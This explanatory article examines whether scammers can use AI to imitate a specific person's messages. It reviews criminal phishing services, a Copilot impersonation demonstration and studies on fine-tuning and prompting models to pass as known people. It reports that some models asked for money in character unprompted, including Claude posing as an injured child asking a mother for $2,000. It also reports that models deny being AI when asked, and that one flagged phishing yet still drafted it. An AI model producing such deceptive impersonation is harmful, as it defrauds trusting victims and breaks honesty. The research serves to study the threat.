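In September 2026, the Russian commentator Vladimir Zykov, editor of the analytical publication Runet, warned about AI imitating a person's writing. He told the state broadcaster RT that a model with access to someone's messages can pick out their typical phrases, favourite words, sentence length and punctuation (Рункевич, 2026). The news agency ABN 24 also reports his view that the imitation improves with the number of messages and that AI can fit the cover story to each contact (Твердов, 2026).

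Zykov concedes that the fake may not be perfect. Humour, mistakes about shared memories or an odd reaction to an unexpected question can give it away. A chat history would help the model with some of this because it contains old jokes and many shared memories, but it would not help with events that neither friend mentioned in writing, such as a dinner together.

The warning describes what scammers could do and cites no victim, account or investigation. RT's headline likewise says that scammers "can" copy a way of writing. ABN 24's page title, however, says that scammers have already learned to fake communication and that even jokes no longer guarantee anything. The claim about jokes contradicts the article itself, which lists humour among the things that can expose a fake. Researchers at Princeton have since tested how convincing such imitation can be, but a laboratory result would not show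 that criminals use it.

### The search for a confirmed case

The nearest evidence from real crime comes from business email. EvilTokens is a service that rents out tools for breaking into Microsoft accounts. OECD's *AI-Augmented EvilTokens Phishing Campaign Compromises Hundreds Daily* (2026) reports that criminals have used it to compromise hundreds of accounts a day since early 2026. Cisco Talos' *ARToken inside an EvilTokens affiliate panel targeting Microsoft 365* gives the price as $1,500, plus $500 a month. One AI model rates how much money could be at stake in a stolen mailbox, and another translates the emails. The system also produces three tailored fraud scenarios for each mailbox. Abnormal AI's *EvilTokens* adds that a model extracts financial information from the emails, and that customers can get an alert whenever a phrase such as "wire transfer" appears in any mailbox they control.

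A rival service, Kali365, uses Anthropic's Claude to read intercepted email threads and write fraudulent messages that fit them, according to Paubox's *Kali365 uses Claude AI to launch fraud from victims own inboxes*. The FBI's May 2026 warning about Kali365, as Paubox quotes it, mentions AI-generated phishing messages and campaign templates but not imitating a particular person.

Unlike the Brazilian WhatsApp malware, these services use AI on stolen correspondence. Descriptions of them cover what to ask for and whom to ask, but do not mention copying the mailbox owner's style. Some imitation may happen anyway, because a model given an email thread in its prompt tends to pick up the tone of the emails, much as it does when prompted with writing samples.

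eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* comes closer. It covers an attack that the security company Barracuda presented in August 2026, in which someone who controlled an employee's mailbox asked Microsoft's assistant Copilot to write to the chief executive. Copilot used the existing emails to match the employee's style. The chief executive clicked on a link to a supposed invoice, and the attacker captured the login session and got into that mailbox too. The attacker did not have to train a model or even copy the emails elsewhere, because the assistant could already read them.

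It is unclear whether this happened to a real company or Barracuda staged it to demonstrate the risk. If it was real, the attacker used stolen email to imitate the sender's style. But the style may not have mattered, because the message came from a colleague's genuine account, which might have been enough by itself.

AI companies can see what scammers ask their models to do, so their misuse reports are a good place to look for firmer proof. In a case OpenAI disclosed in August 2026, a group in Poipet, Cambodia, used ChatGPT for romance, investment and fake police scams. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes invented personas, drafted messages and evidence of hundreds of victims, but no imitation of anyone the victims knew. One case isn't enough to generalize about all the misuse that AI companies have detected.

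Scammers use language models to write in a real person's name. *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam* (Poldrack, 2026) describes an email of 6 October, supposedly from the bestselling author David Epstein, that praised Poldrack's book. It began "Hi, Poldrack" and came from a Gmail address. Poldrack answered in earnest, then became fairly sure that no human was writing the replies. The scammer had not taken over Epstein's account or any private conversation, and Poldrack had no long correspondence with Epstein to compare the emails with.

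None of these reports confirms that a scammer used AI to imitate an account's owner from stolen private chats. Such a case would be hard to prove. A cloned voice leaves a recording that the owner can deny making, but any attentive person could write a convincing imitation of the owner's text messages without AI. Investigators would probably need the scammer's computer or the AI company's records to tell whether AI was used.

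## The Princeton test of models trained on a person's messages

Researchers can test whether a model passes for someone the reader knows, even though proving that a model wrote a particular scam message is hard. In *IMPersona* (2025), Shi, Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton University trained language models on the private messages of 12 people. They asked these people's relatives, friends and acquaintances to chat with either a model or the real person and decide which it was. The best model passed as the real person in 44.44% of its conversations, while the real people were correctly identified in 70.53% of theirs.

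### How the test worked

All 114 participants knew the person in question at least slightly, and a few were close family. In each round, a participant opened a plain chat page, received a topic and exchanged messages with an unseen partner for three minutes. The participant then rated the partner from 1 ("definitely AI") to 7 ("definitely human") and gave a reason. Before the next round, the researchers revealed whether the partner was human or AI. The participants held more than 1,000 conversations, about nine each.

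The researchers wrote 120 topics of two kinds. General topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, mainly tested whether the model could write like the person. Personal topics, such as a favourite vacation, also tested what it knew about the person's life. The two kinds overlapped, because a participant could steer a chat about pizza towards a dinner they had shared with the person.

Instant replies would reveal a chatbot, so the researchers matched each model's replies to the real person's typing speed and added random pauses. They also varied the order of the models so that none always came first or last. Everyone whose messages were in the training data had consented, including the friends in the conversations. The 12 people controlled what their own models sent, to keep private information from leaking.

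### Style from training, facts from a memory

The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1, a small, openly available model, for each person. They turned the person's message history into thousands of examples, each pairing part of a conversation with the reply the person sent next. If a friend once asked "are you coming tonight?" and the person answered "ya prob, bit late tho", training makes the model slightly more likely to give that reply to that question. Together, thousands of these adjustments lead the model to imitate the person's style.

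The researchers trained only a small set of added numbers and left most of the original model unchanged, which preserved its general ability to hold a conversation. When they trained the whole model instead, it switched topics at random more often.

Fine-tuning is less suited to teaching facts. Four messages about a trip to Lisbon, out of 13,000, hardly change the model's probabilities, so it may later invent a different trip that sounds just as likely. The researchers therefore gave some of the models a searchable memory. Another language model summarised the person's old conversations as short notes, combined related notes into broader ones, and grouped those under general themes, such as taking part in quiz competitions from 2018 to 2020. During a chat, a separate program picked the themes that fitted the conversation, opened the notes under them and passed up to seven notes to the model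 writing the replies.

For comparison, the researchers tested three larger commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1, without further training. They gave these models the same memory and showed them the person's style by including one real chat of 15 to 38 messages in their instructions (prompting with samples).

### What the pass rates mean

| Who answered | Conversations | Pass rate | Standard error (percentage points) |
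|---|---|---|---|
| The real person | 285 | 70.53% | 2.70 |
| Fine-tuned on the full history, with layered memory | 108 | 44.44% | 4.78 |
| Fine-tuned on the full history, no memory | 93 | 42.11% | 4.62 |
| Fine-tuned on the full history, with a simpler search | 48 | 40.81% | 6.79 |
| Fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, with layered memory | 111 | 35.14% | 4.53 |
| Fine-tuned on 500 examples, with layered memory | 94 | 25.43% | 4.48 |
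| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with layered memory | 96 | 25.00% | 3.95 |
| o1, prompted, with layered memory | 90 | 12.50% | 3.38 |
| GPT-4o, prompted, with layered memory | 93 | 5.41% | 2.15 |

The standard error is how much a rate would typically vary by chance if the researchers repeated the test. The true rate is usually within two standard errors of the measured one. The actual uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the same participants judged many conversations and only 12 people were imitated. Several published conversation counts do not quite match the rates beside them, but the differences are too small to change the ranking.

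Participants accepted the real person 70.53% of the time, so a perfect imitation would have scored about the same. In the other conversations with real people, they took someone they knew for an AI because they expected to meet machines. That expectation was reasonable, since only 285 of the 1,018 conversations in the results involved a human. The best model passed a little under two-thirds as often as the real people, and the gap of 26 percentage points is far too large to be chance.

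Friends and relatives could tell the best model from the real person, but not reliably. They were right about the real person in 70.53% of cases and about the best model in 55.56%. In an even mix of the two, they would have been right 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In an even mix of the real person and GPT-4o, they would have been right 83% of the time.

The memory's effect is uncertain. The pass rate was 42.11% without it and 44.44% with it, a difference of 2.3 points with a standard error of almost seven. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 15. With the memory, average ratings rose from 3.50 to 4.17 for personal topics but fell from 3.48 to 3.19 for general topics, and neither change is large enough to rule out chance. Shi and colleagues cite the ratings for personal topics as evidence of clear benefits.

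Training on more examples made a clearer difference. With the memory included in every test, the pass rate rose from about 25% after 500 examples to 35% after 4,000 and 44% after the full history, which averaged 13,000 examples.

It is harder to tell how much fine-tuning itself helped, because the trained models had seen far more of the person's writing than the prompted ones. Shi and colleagues write that 500 examples were enough to beat the best prompted model, but the difference was less than half a percentage point. Claude came just as close after seeing a single short chat. None of the prompted models received several hundred of the person's messages, which a criminal with a stolen chat history could easily supply.

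How human a prompted model seems also depends heavily on its instructions. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a test in which people chatted with a stranger and a model at the same time and had to pick the human. They picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of cases when its instructions described a detailed character to play, and in 36% of cases without that description. The instructions given to GPT-4o and o1 may therefore partly explain their low scores in the Princeton test.

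### Who was fooled, and by what

People who seldom texted the person being imitated were easier to fool, even if they were close. Some friends and siblings who rarely texted had trouble recognising each other. Among participants' characteristics, only how often they texted the person and how much experience they had with AI significantly predicted accuracy, and the type of model mattered more than either.

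This result makes sense, because two sisters who usually talk on the phone may know each other well without knowing how the other types. Most people have relatives and old friends who would help in an emergency but have not had a text from them in months, and the result suggests that these contacts are at risk in a real scam.

The prompted models usually failed because their replies were overdone. In one chat, Claude used abbreviations such as "ngl" and "tbh" while saying it regretted missing a Christmas party. The participant rated it 2 out of 7 because the person it was imitating would never have been so enthusiastic. When asked whether college had been worth it, o1 replied with a small essay that mentioned "personal statements and academic articles".

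The fine-tuned models sounded more natural but sometimes switched topics or opinions in the middle of a conversation, perhaps because real text messages often refer to events outside the chat that the model has no access to. With the memory, they sometimes brought up details from it where they did not belong.

Participants often forgave such mistakes. When asked to name a class it had skipped, the best model wrote that it had skipped an insane number of classes, then that it had not skipped any. The participant gave it the full 7 points because the disdain for humanities classes in its answer seemed typical of the person. Another model, which had no memory, wrote that it had bought and sold an expensive camera. The participant did not remember the real person being interested in photography, but replied "I had no idea you did that" and rated the model 6.

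Personal topics did not expose the best model, perhaps because even good friends do not know everything about each other, so a recipient can mistake an invented fact for a true one they had not heard. The model's average rating was higher on personal topics (4.17) than on general ones (3.19), and the same was true of the real people (5.05 and 4.39).

### Later tests with friends as judges

No published study has repeated the Princeton test with the strongest models of 2026. Two 2026 studies also asked people to judge imitations of someone they knew, but both used fairly old or small models and different rules.

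*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Illinois, describes a system that imitated its first author. The system drew on ten years of his conversations, a total of 434,085 messages, about 39% of them written by him. The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro without further training. For each reply, a search program found 50 relevant passages from the messages and added them to the model's instructions, along with a personality profile, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography.

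In each game, a friend of the author chatted with two players and had to decide which one was really him. The players discussed an imaginary emergency, such as a baby elephant stuck on the roof of a skyscraper, for up to ten minutes. The 20 friends had known him for two to 13 years, and the researchers did not tell them that AI was involved.

The friends picked the system over the author himself in 7 of 20 games, and over another friend imitating him in 7 of 10. With so few games, neither result differs reliably from chance. The 35% success rate against the author is also not comparable with Princeton's 44.44%, because the friends here had to choose between two players, so a perfect imitation would have won half the time.

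The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. Several recognised the author's style but found it exaggerated, with too many emojis and the greeting "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. One noted that he did say "let's gooooo", but usually at the end of a conversation. Another had called him incompetent and expected him to argue, but the system did not. One friend recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party together. The system was given the same exchange but did not mention New Orleans.

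Earlier versions of the system showed how much a person's style depends on who is reading. The model's messages were polite and reserved when Wellyanto and colleagues used only the author's WhatsApp messages, which were mostly to family, and aggressively flirtatious when they used only his Tinder messages. A scammer who used samples from the wrong relationship could therefore produce a message that is typical of the account's owner but sounds strange to the recipient. The chat history in a hijacked account would show the scammer how the owner writes to each contact.

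The other study, *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), used more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked sets of answers to a question by how likely each answer was to be the volunteer's. One answer in each set was the volunteer's, and the others came from different versions of a small model. The friends ranked the real answer first most often. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, ranked some of the model's answers above the real ones.

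The versions with both fine-tuning and access to old messages did best. Fine-tuning helped more with everyday chat, and the stored messages helped more with opinions and preferences. When Guo and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with the same model plus a search of old messages, the judges ranked the version with search higher in 61% of comparisons. Access to facts therefore seems to help, although the Princeton result alone could not establish this. The friends judged single answers to set questions, so the study does not show how long either version could keep up a conversation.

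The best results for a newer model come from tests with strangers. In a follow-up to the San Diego test, people picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time after chatting for 15 minutes (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). In the earlier five-minute tests, students at the university were slightly better at identifying the human than people recruited online, possibly because they could ask each other about life on campus. Friends and relatives share much more than a campus, so the 59% result is a poor guide to how well GPT-5 would imitate someone the judge knows.

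A current model trained on the same messages would probably beat the Princeton scores. The small 2024 model wandered off the subject and contradicted itself within three lines, and newer models make such mistakes less often. Nobody has measured how much closer to 70.53% a newer model would come.

### The cost, and requests for money

Fine-tuning a model on one person's messages cost Shi and colleagues less than $5 in computing. The system in Illinois needed no training, and each reply cost about four cents. Wellyanto and colleagues conclude that a motivated individual could build something similar and use it for phishing. However, the author took the personality test and wrote the autobiography himself, and a criminal would have neither. An attacker could use a model to infer some of this information from the chats, though the researchers note that chats rarely include basic facts about a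 person's life.

The Princeton researchers also tested whether models would ask for money while playing a particular person. Many refused when asked directly, but all eventually took part in scenarios involving financial deception, and some asked for money in character without being explicitly told to. In a published example, Claude poses as a son or daughter who has been in a car accident. It mentions a concussion, apologises for damaging the car the parents helped to buy, and asks the mother for help with medical bills of more than $2,000.

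The message uses details about the family as a scammer would want. Shi and colleagues present it as an example of what the model would write. They tested only whether participants recognised the person, not how many mothers would pay. Their models are also several generations old, so current ones may respond differently.

### From a test page to a hijacked account

The Princeton participants could use only two of the five things a recipient can check, writing style and shared knowledge. They saw a blank page, whereas the contact of a hijacked account sees a friend's name and photograph above their old messages. They also knew that many of their partners were machines. Most participants were computer science students in their early twenties with some experience of AI, and Shi and colleagues expect a broader group would have been easier to fool.

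Several experiments suggest that people rarely suspect AI unless someone mentions it:

- Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 people to imagine receiving an email, in some cases from someone close to them. Those who heard nothing about AI judged the sender almost exactly as favourably as those who knew that a person had written every word. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages themselves in the previous two weeks.
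- When the Illinois researchers asked the 20 friends afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, only six said they had suspected it.
- In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people worked with teammates by text message. They labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the human ones, so they were barely distinguishing between them.

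A victim who receives a message from a friend's real account has even less reason to suspect AI, so the best Princeton model would probably pass more often in a real scam than it did in the test.

Impersonation was easier in the test than in fraud for other reasons. Nobody asked the participants to click a link or send money. A person may ignore an odd sentence in a chat about pizza toppings but become alarmed if it comes with a request for $1,000. The chats ended after three minutes, and the participants could not phone the person being imitated. The target of a real scam can take an hour to think, ask a relative or call that person.

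The researchers also had more material than many attackers would, with full message histories going as far back as 2015. A linked WhatsApp device can receive a year of text. For someone who sends 20 messages a day, that would provide at most 7,300 training examples, because people often send several messages as one reply, which makes a single example. That maximum is between the 4,000 examples that led to a pass rate of 35% and the average of 13,000 used for the best result.

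The participants also had to answer a different question from the one a scam's recipient faces. They were choosing between the real person and an AI, so a stiff or overexcited sentence counted against the model. The recipient has to decide whether the friend or someone else wrote the message, and might take a stiff sentence to mean that the friend is busy.

A scammer could also imitate an account's owner without AI. The Illinois researchers first ran their game with groups of three friends and no machine, and the friend pretending to be someone else won 13 of 30 rounds. People who know someone well can evidently imitate that person's messages quite successfully. A scammer starts without this knowledge but can gain some by reading the chats, though more slowly than a model.

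Only one of these experiments tested whether people who did not know they were talking to an AI would do what it asked. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues had 22 people chat on WhatsApp with two new acquaintances for a week. The participants believed both were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each acquaintance asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human 18%.

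The difference is about six people, and the two acquaintances recommended different apps for different reasons. The people playing the human acquaintance were also university employees with six hours of training, who may be less persuasive than professional scammers. Gressel and colleagues still show that an AI can win enough trust in a week to get some people to act on a request. Their AI posed as a stranger and had to build that trust from nothing. Someone using a hijacked account starts with the trust the owner has built over years, but can lose it by not sounding like the owner.

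The 44.44% pass rate shows that a cheap model could imitate a particular person well enough to fool many people who were looking for a machine. It cannot be used to estimate the share of people who would pay a scammer. How much such imitation would add to a scam already sent from a trusted contact's account, in an existing conversation, remains untested.

### Questions that expose an imitator

The participants who did best in the Princeton test asked about the present. During a chat about watching football with friends, for example, a question about the recent Super Bowl halftime show exposed the model. Questions about where the partner was and what was happening there also exposed the model. The models could not search the web, their training had ended months earlier, and their memory contained only old messages.

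Asking "Are you AI?" did not help, because the models stayed in character and deflected the question. Tricks for exposing a chatbot were also unreliable, since most participants knew only old or widely publicised ones.

Shi and colleagues call ignorance of current events a consistent weakness of language models, but this no longer holds for a model that can search the web, which can read about a halftime show within minutes and check the weather in any city. Software can also give a model access to a person's messages as they arrive. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) describes an add-on, released in August, that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's Apple Messages, draft replies and send them. The user has to install it and grant several permissions, and OpenAI says ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for it. An attacker with a linked device already sees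 new messages and could pass them to a model.

The table compares how different models would handle such questions. The first column of results comes from the Princeton test, except for the row on the unrecorded dinner. That entry and those in the other columns are inferences from what each model could look up.

| The recipient asks about | Princeton models | Model with web search | Model with web search and new messages |
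|---|---|---|---|
| A recent public event | Exposed | Can look it up | Can look it up |
| The owner's surroundings | Exposed | Can guess if it knows the city | Often knows, if the owner has told anyone |
| A dinner that nobody wrote about | Would have to invent an answer | Would have to invent an answer | Would have to invent an answer |
| Whether it is an AI | Denies or deflects | Can deny it | Can deny it |

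The best questions now concern something that both friends know but neither has put in writing. Such things can be hard to find because people arrange dinners by text, send photos of them and thank each other the next day. It is better to ask what someone said at dinner than where they ate. A question about the account owner's surroundings can still work if the owner has not mentioned them to anyone and the recipient knows the right answer.

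A deliberate mistake might also work, such as asking how the weekend in Lisbon was when the friend had spent it at home. The Illinois system let an insult pass that the real author would have answered, and a model that is too agreeable might also accept an invented trip. No one has tested this, and a model that can check the owner's messages might notice the error.

A wrong or evasive answer does not prove that someone has hijacked the friend's account. People forget what they said at dinner, answer a different question or write back in a hurry.

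## How much text a model needs to copy a writer's style

The best Princeton models learned from an average of 13,000 examples each. Research on smaller samples seems contradictory. A group in Austria trained models on 75 of a person's emails, and acquaintances found most of the results believable. But when two researchers in Australia gave six leading models about 2,100 words by one person, five almost never matched that person's style closely enough to pass a statistical test.

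### A model trained on 75 emails

In *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025) argue that imitating a particular person's writing has become cheap enough to do at scale. They expect criminals to send phishing emails that imitate a particular sender and are also tailored to the recipient. They also warn that people could use imitation for revenge, for example by sending a rude resignation letter to someone's boss in that person's name.

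Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) built Panza, an assistant that writes emails in its owner's style from short instructions, such as a request to tell Peter the new address. To train it, they first had a language model summarise each of the owner's old emails as an instruction that could have led to it. They then fine-tuned a small open model to turn each instruction back into the email the owner had sent. Training usually took less than an hour, and the finished model runs on a laptop.

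Iofinova and colleagues used this method on the emails of two employees of Enron, the energy company whose correspondence became public after its collapse. The model of "Jeff" generated a request for a friend to lend him money for a new phone, with the phrase "Thanks a bunch". The model of "Kay" generated the same request, but with the detail that she has only enough money for a beeper, which fits emails from around 2001 better than a scam today.

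To measure how close the emails came to the real ones, the Panza researchers mainly used two scores:

- **BLEU** counts the runs of one to four words that the model's email shares with the email the owner sent in the same situation. "We can discuss it on Friday" and "maybe we can discuss it tomorrow" share the run "we can discuss it".
- **MAUVE** compares a whole batch of the model's emails with a batch of the owner's. It is close to 0 if the two batches are very different and close to 1 if they are very similar.

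MAUVE measures style better than BLEU does. Each model's MAUVE score was between 0.6 and 1.0 against its own owner's emails and close to 0 against everyone else's. BLEU scores hardly changed when a model trained on someone else's writing wrote the emails, so they mostly reflect an email's content.

On BLEU, which measures word overlap, models trained on 75 to 100 of a person's emails scored nearly as high as models trained on all the available emails (several hundred for some people). Scores on MAUVE, the measure of style, reached about 85% of their maximum with only 25 emails but took longer to level off. A small sample therefore captures much of a person's style. Beyond 75 to 100 emails, more text adds almost nothing to word overlap but still improves the style match.

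The emails Panza writes average about 75 words, judging by how long it takes to write one. If the owners' own emails were about as long, 75 of them would contain about 5,600 words, the same as 560 ten-word text messages. Someone who sends 20 such messages a day writes that much in four weeks.

### What the evaluators believed

Nicolicioiu and colleagues also asked people who knew an email writer to judge 20 emails each. The evaluators knew that a computer had written some of them. They found these numbers credible:

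| Who wrote the emails | Judged credible |
|---|---|
| The real person | 19 of 25 |
| Model trained on most of the person's emails | 18 of 25 |
| Model trained on 75 emails | 17 of 25 |
| The same model without training | 9 of 25 |

The 75-email model did almost as well as the real writers, but it was tested on only 25 emails, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 83%. The evaluators also differed widely, with one suspecting all five emails from the model with more training and two suspecting none. The study's description mentions three pairs of volunteers, but the results cover five writers.

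The evaluators did not see the earlier messages, so they could not notice when a reply did not fit the conversation. The instructions came from emails the owners had sent, and none of the emails had to persuade anyone to send money. The test is therefore evidence that a model can write a believable routine email from a small sample, but weaker evidence that it can write a believable loan request.

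In another test, people matched emails to four models: two trained on acquaintances of theirs, one trained on Jeff, and one untrained. They identified each acquaintance's model correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. But they could often rule out the untrained model and Jeff's, and guessing between the remaining two would be right 50% of the time. The acquaintances' styles were therefore harder to tell apart than the comparison with 25% suggests.

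### Why watermarks and refusals help little

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that lets a detector recognise its text. Iofinova and colleagues argue that an email or tweet is often too short for a detector to find the pattern. Fine-tuning also changes which words the model prefers, and an attacker can have a second model rephrase the text. If the attacker runs an open model on their own computer, no company can monitor its output.

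Models trained to refuse harmful requests can still miss a scam message, because it can look like an ordinary favour. Iofinova and colleagues tried four requests on five models of the time, including one for a letter asking a friend for an urgent $200 loan through an unfamiliar website. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku showed meaningful resistance. It identified the loan request as phishing, but still wrote a version that asked for a bank transfer instead of using the link. Newer models may respond differently, and four requests are too few to compare companies. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, even unintentionally.

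One of the four objections the position paper answers is that impersonation is a problem but copying someone's style does not make it worse. Iofinova and colleagues reply that the threat is credible enough to act on before anyone has measured it fully, and that the imitated person is a second victim with few ways to seek redress. This is a reasonable case for precaution, but it does not establish how many more people would fall for a scam if it copied someone's style.

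Another objection is that digital signatures, which prove where a message came from, would solve the problem. The paper agrees that signatures are useful but expects them to spread slowly, and notes that an acquaintance with access to the victim's devices could send a false message with a valid signature. In many account takeovers, the scammer's messages would normally pass the check too, because the signature identifies the account and not the person typing.

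Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the authors do not think it is enough to say that defences follow every new technology in time. They also think researchers bear some responsibility for such risks, because the people who develop a technology are well placed to see how others might misuse it. They want distributors to control downloads of open models more strictly and perhaps to mark each copy so that investigators can trace it.

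### Six models and 100 reviewers

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) prompted models available in December 2025 and January 2026 with writing samples instead of fine-tuning them. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with a very consistent style. In each trial, they gave a model three reviews by one person and asked it to write a new review of 600 to 900 words about a different kind of product. Some prompts gave only brief instructions, while others described what to imitate and forbade copying. Each model wrote 400 reviews.

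To compare the styles, Gupta and Ishihara used LUAR, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Its developers trained it on Reddit posts so that texts by the same author produce similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the distance between two texts depends on the angle between their arrows:

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle

Arrows that point the same way have a distance of 0, and arrows at right angles have a distance of 1. Two genuine reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, compared with 0.371 for two by different people. A threshold of 0.265, an angle of about 43 degrees, best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs. An imitation succeeded if its distance from the person's reviews was below this threshold.

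| Model | Average distance | Imitations below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.449 | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.45–0.47, depending on the prompt | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% |

On average, every model except Gemini was further in style from the person it was imitating than one human reviewer typically is from another. The models also kept enough of their own habits that a separate program, looking only at words and word pairs, could identify whether a review came from a person or from a particular one of the six models with about 87% accuracy. More detailed instructions made little difference for most models, and Grok did worse with them.

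Some of these habits might be trivial. Contractions such as "don't" and "I've" were among the most useful clues for telling the writers apart, and several appear twice in the list, probably because one version has a straight apostrophe and the other a curly one. If so, a scammer could remove part of the evidence with a search and replace, and few recipients would have noticed the difference anyway.

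The choice of reviewers probably helped the models. Even within this group, most models were best at imitating the writers whose style was most consistent, while an unusual style made no reliable difference. The benefit of consistency gives a scammer another reason to take samples only from the account owner's chat with the intended recipient.

### Copying instead of imitating

Gemini scored better because it copied sentences from the samples. Its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sample sentences under the brief instructions and 690 under the instructions that forbade copying, or three or four per review. When Gupta and Ishihara compared each person's two sets of genuine reviews, they found only 58 matches among all 100 people. Gemini also reused sentences with small changes. For example, one reviewer had written that "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini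 replaced "fitbit" with "the developers".

Gupta and Ishihara conclude that Gemini had mostly reused text and had not learned the reviewers' styles. That is a fair conclusion about the model's abilities, but a scammer has no reason to avoid copying. Scammers on Telegram already replay owners' old voice messages, and a model with access to a chat history could similarly reuse "sorry, only just saw this" or the owner's usual way of asking a favour. It would still have to write new text for the amount requested and the reason, and the recipient might recognise a long or memorable sentence.

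### Can imitation deceive an authorship test?

Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. Forensic linguists use it in criminal cases, where they can find differences that an ordinary reader may miss. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but linguists later showed that he put them in different grammatical positions than she did.

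Zeng and Nini asked GPT-4o to rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of ordinary people. They tried four ways of prompting, from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model planned several versions and chose the best by voting. Six authorship tests rejected most of the imitations, though one test often gave inconclusive results. The results were least certain for emails and most certain for tweets. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also reports that prompted models had trouble imitating people's styles, especially when the writing was informal and varied.

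Some tests rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than texts written by the wrong person. For emails, the program LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for the imitations. GPT-4o used a wider vocabulary than people, who repeat their favourite words and phrases, and Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR partly detects machine writing in general. Gupta and Ishihara also used LUAR, so some of their models may have failed because their output read like machine writing, even where they had picked up some of the reviewer's style.

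In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) had more success against a single authorship test, using small open models to rewrite fan fiction in the style of five prolific authors. The test accepted 78% of the imitations in the best case, and 50% to 55% on average with the two main models. For four of the five authors, three sample stories worked better than one of the other amounts tried, and using every available story often made the result worse. Zeng and Nini had less success with GPT-4o, a more capable model, which suggests that success depends heavily on the test and the kind of writing.

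### Why the results can both be right

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| Study | How the imitator learned | What it had to write | Who or what judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolicioiu and colleagues | Fine-tuning on 75 emails | Single emails | Acquaintances | 68% credible |
| Gupta and Ishihara | Prompting with three reviews | Long reviews | Distance measure | 0% to 32.5% accepted |
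| Zeng and Nini | Prompting with samples | Emails, and batches of texts or tweets | Six authorship tests | Mostly rejected |
| Alperin and colleagues | Mainly prompting with stories | Fan fiction | One authorship test | About half accepted |

The training method probably explains part of the gap. Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave GPT-4o all of two people's emails, except those held back for testing, and asked it to write as they would. It scored less than 0.01 on MAUVE for both, while Panza scored 0.96 and 0.93, even though GPT-4o had more examples to work from. An attacker with a few hundred messages may therefore get better results by fine-tuning a small model than by pasting them all into a stronger one, at least with models of that generation.

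The kind of text also matters, because a work email that confirms a meeting leaves little room for personality, while a 700-word review gives an imitator many chances to make mistakes. A program that compares hundreds of features at once may also detect large differences in wording that sounds only slightly wrong to an acquaintance. Zeng and Nini warn that texts which fail authorship tests could still deceive people, as do Gupta and Ishihara. None of the studies in the table ran authorship tests on the fine-tuned emails or showed the prompted reviews to people who knew the reviewers. Either experiment would help separate the effect of the training method from the effect of using a person or a program as the judge.

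### A message of ten words

An authorship test is of little use to someone who receives a short chat message. Alperin and colleagues used passages of about 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), which earlier research had identified as the minimum for such a test. That is roughly 190 words, or 19 messages of ten words each, and many scams would be over before the recipient had that much text. The test could be more useful to an investigator who later had the whole conversation, for example to support an account owner who denies having written the messages.

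Zeng and Nini also removed emojis from the text messages and shortened stretched words such as "sooo" before testing. This makes sense for a study of deeper writing habits, but a friend is likely to notice emojis and spelling, as the victim in the Rivne district did.

In a small student study, *The Impact of Message Length and Medium on Imitation Attack Creation*, Lazbin (2018) paid online workers to imitate other people's messages without AI. Ten other workers read four messages by one person and decided whether a fifth was by the same writer or an imitator. They were right about 62% of the time for emails of 300 characters and about 54% of the time for texts of 90 characters, or about 16 words. The result for texts was not measurably better than guessing in such a small study.

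These readers did not know the people they were judging, and a close friend would probably do better. Still, if untrained people can imitate a short text passably, a language model can't do much better. A message such as "hey, are you around? need a quick favour" contains almost no style to imitate. Its credibility depends on the account, the earlier conversation and whether the owner would write at that moment. A fine-tuned model is more useful if the conversation continues.

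All the studies here measured things such as similarity or belief. None tested whether friends who have had no warning act on a short exchange from a real account more often when the messages copy the owner's style. That would matter most to this recipient, but it is harder to measure.

### Assistants that can already read the owner's messages

Mainstream products such as Microsoft's Copilot and the ChatGPT add-on for Apple Messages can now use a person's earlier messages to draft new ones. In 2024, Nicolicioiu and colleagues mentioned Google's Gemini as a service with tools for personalising text. Panza has a browser extension that adds a button to Gmail. The owner types an instruction, and the extension replaces it with a finished draft.

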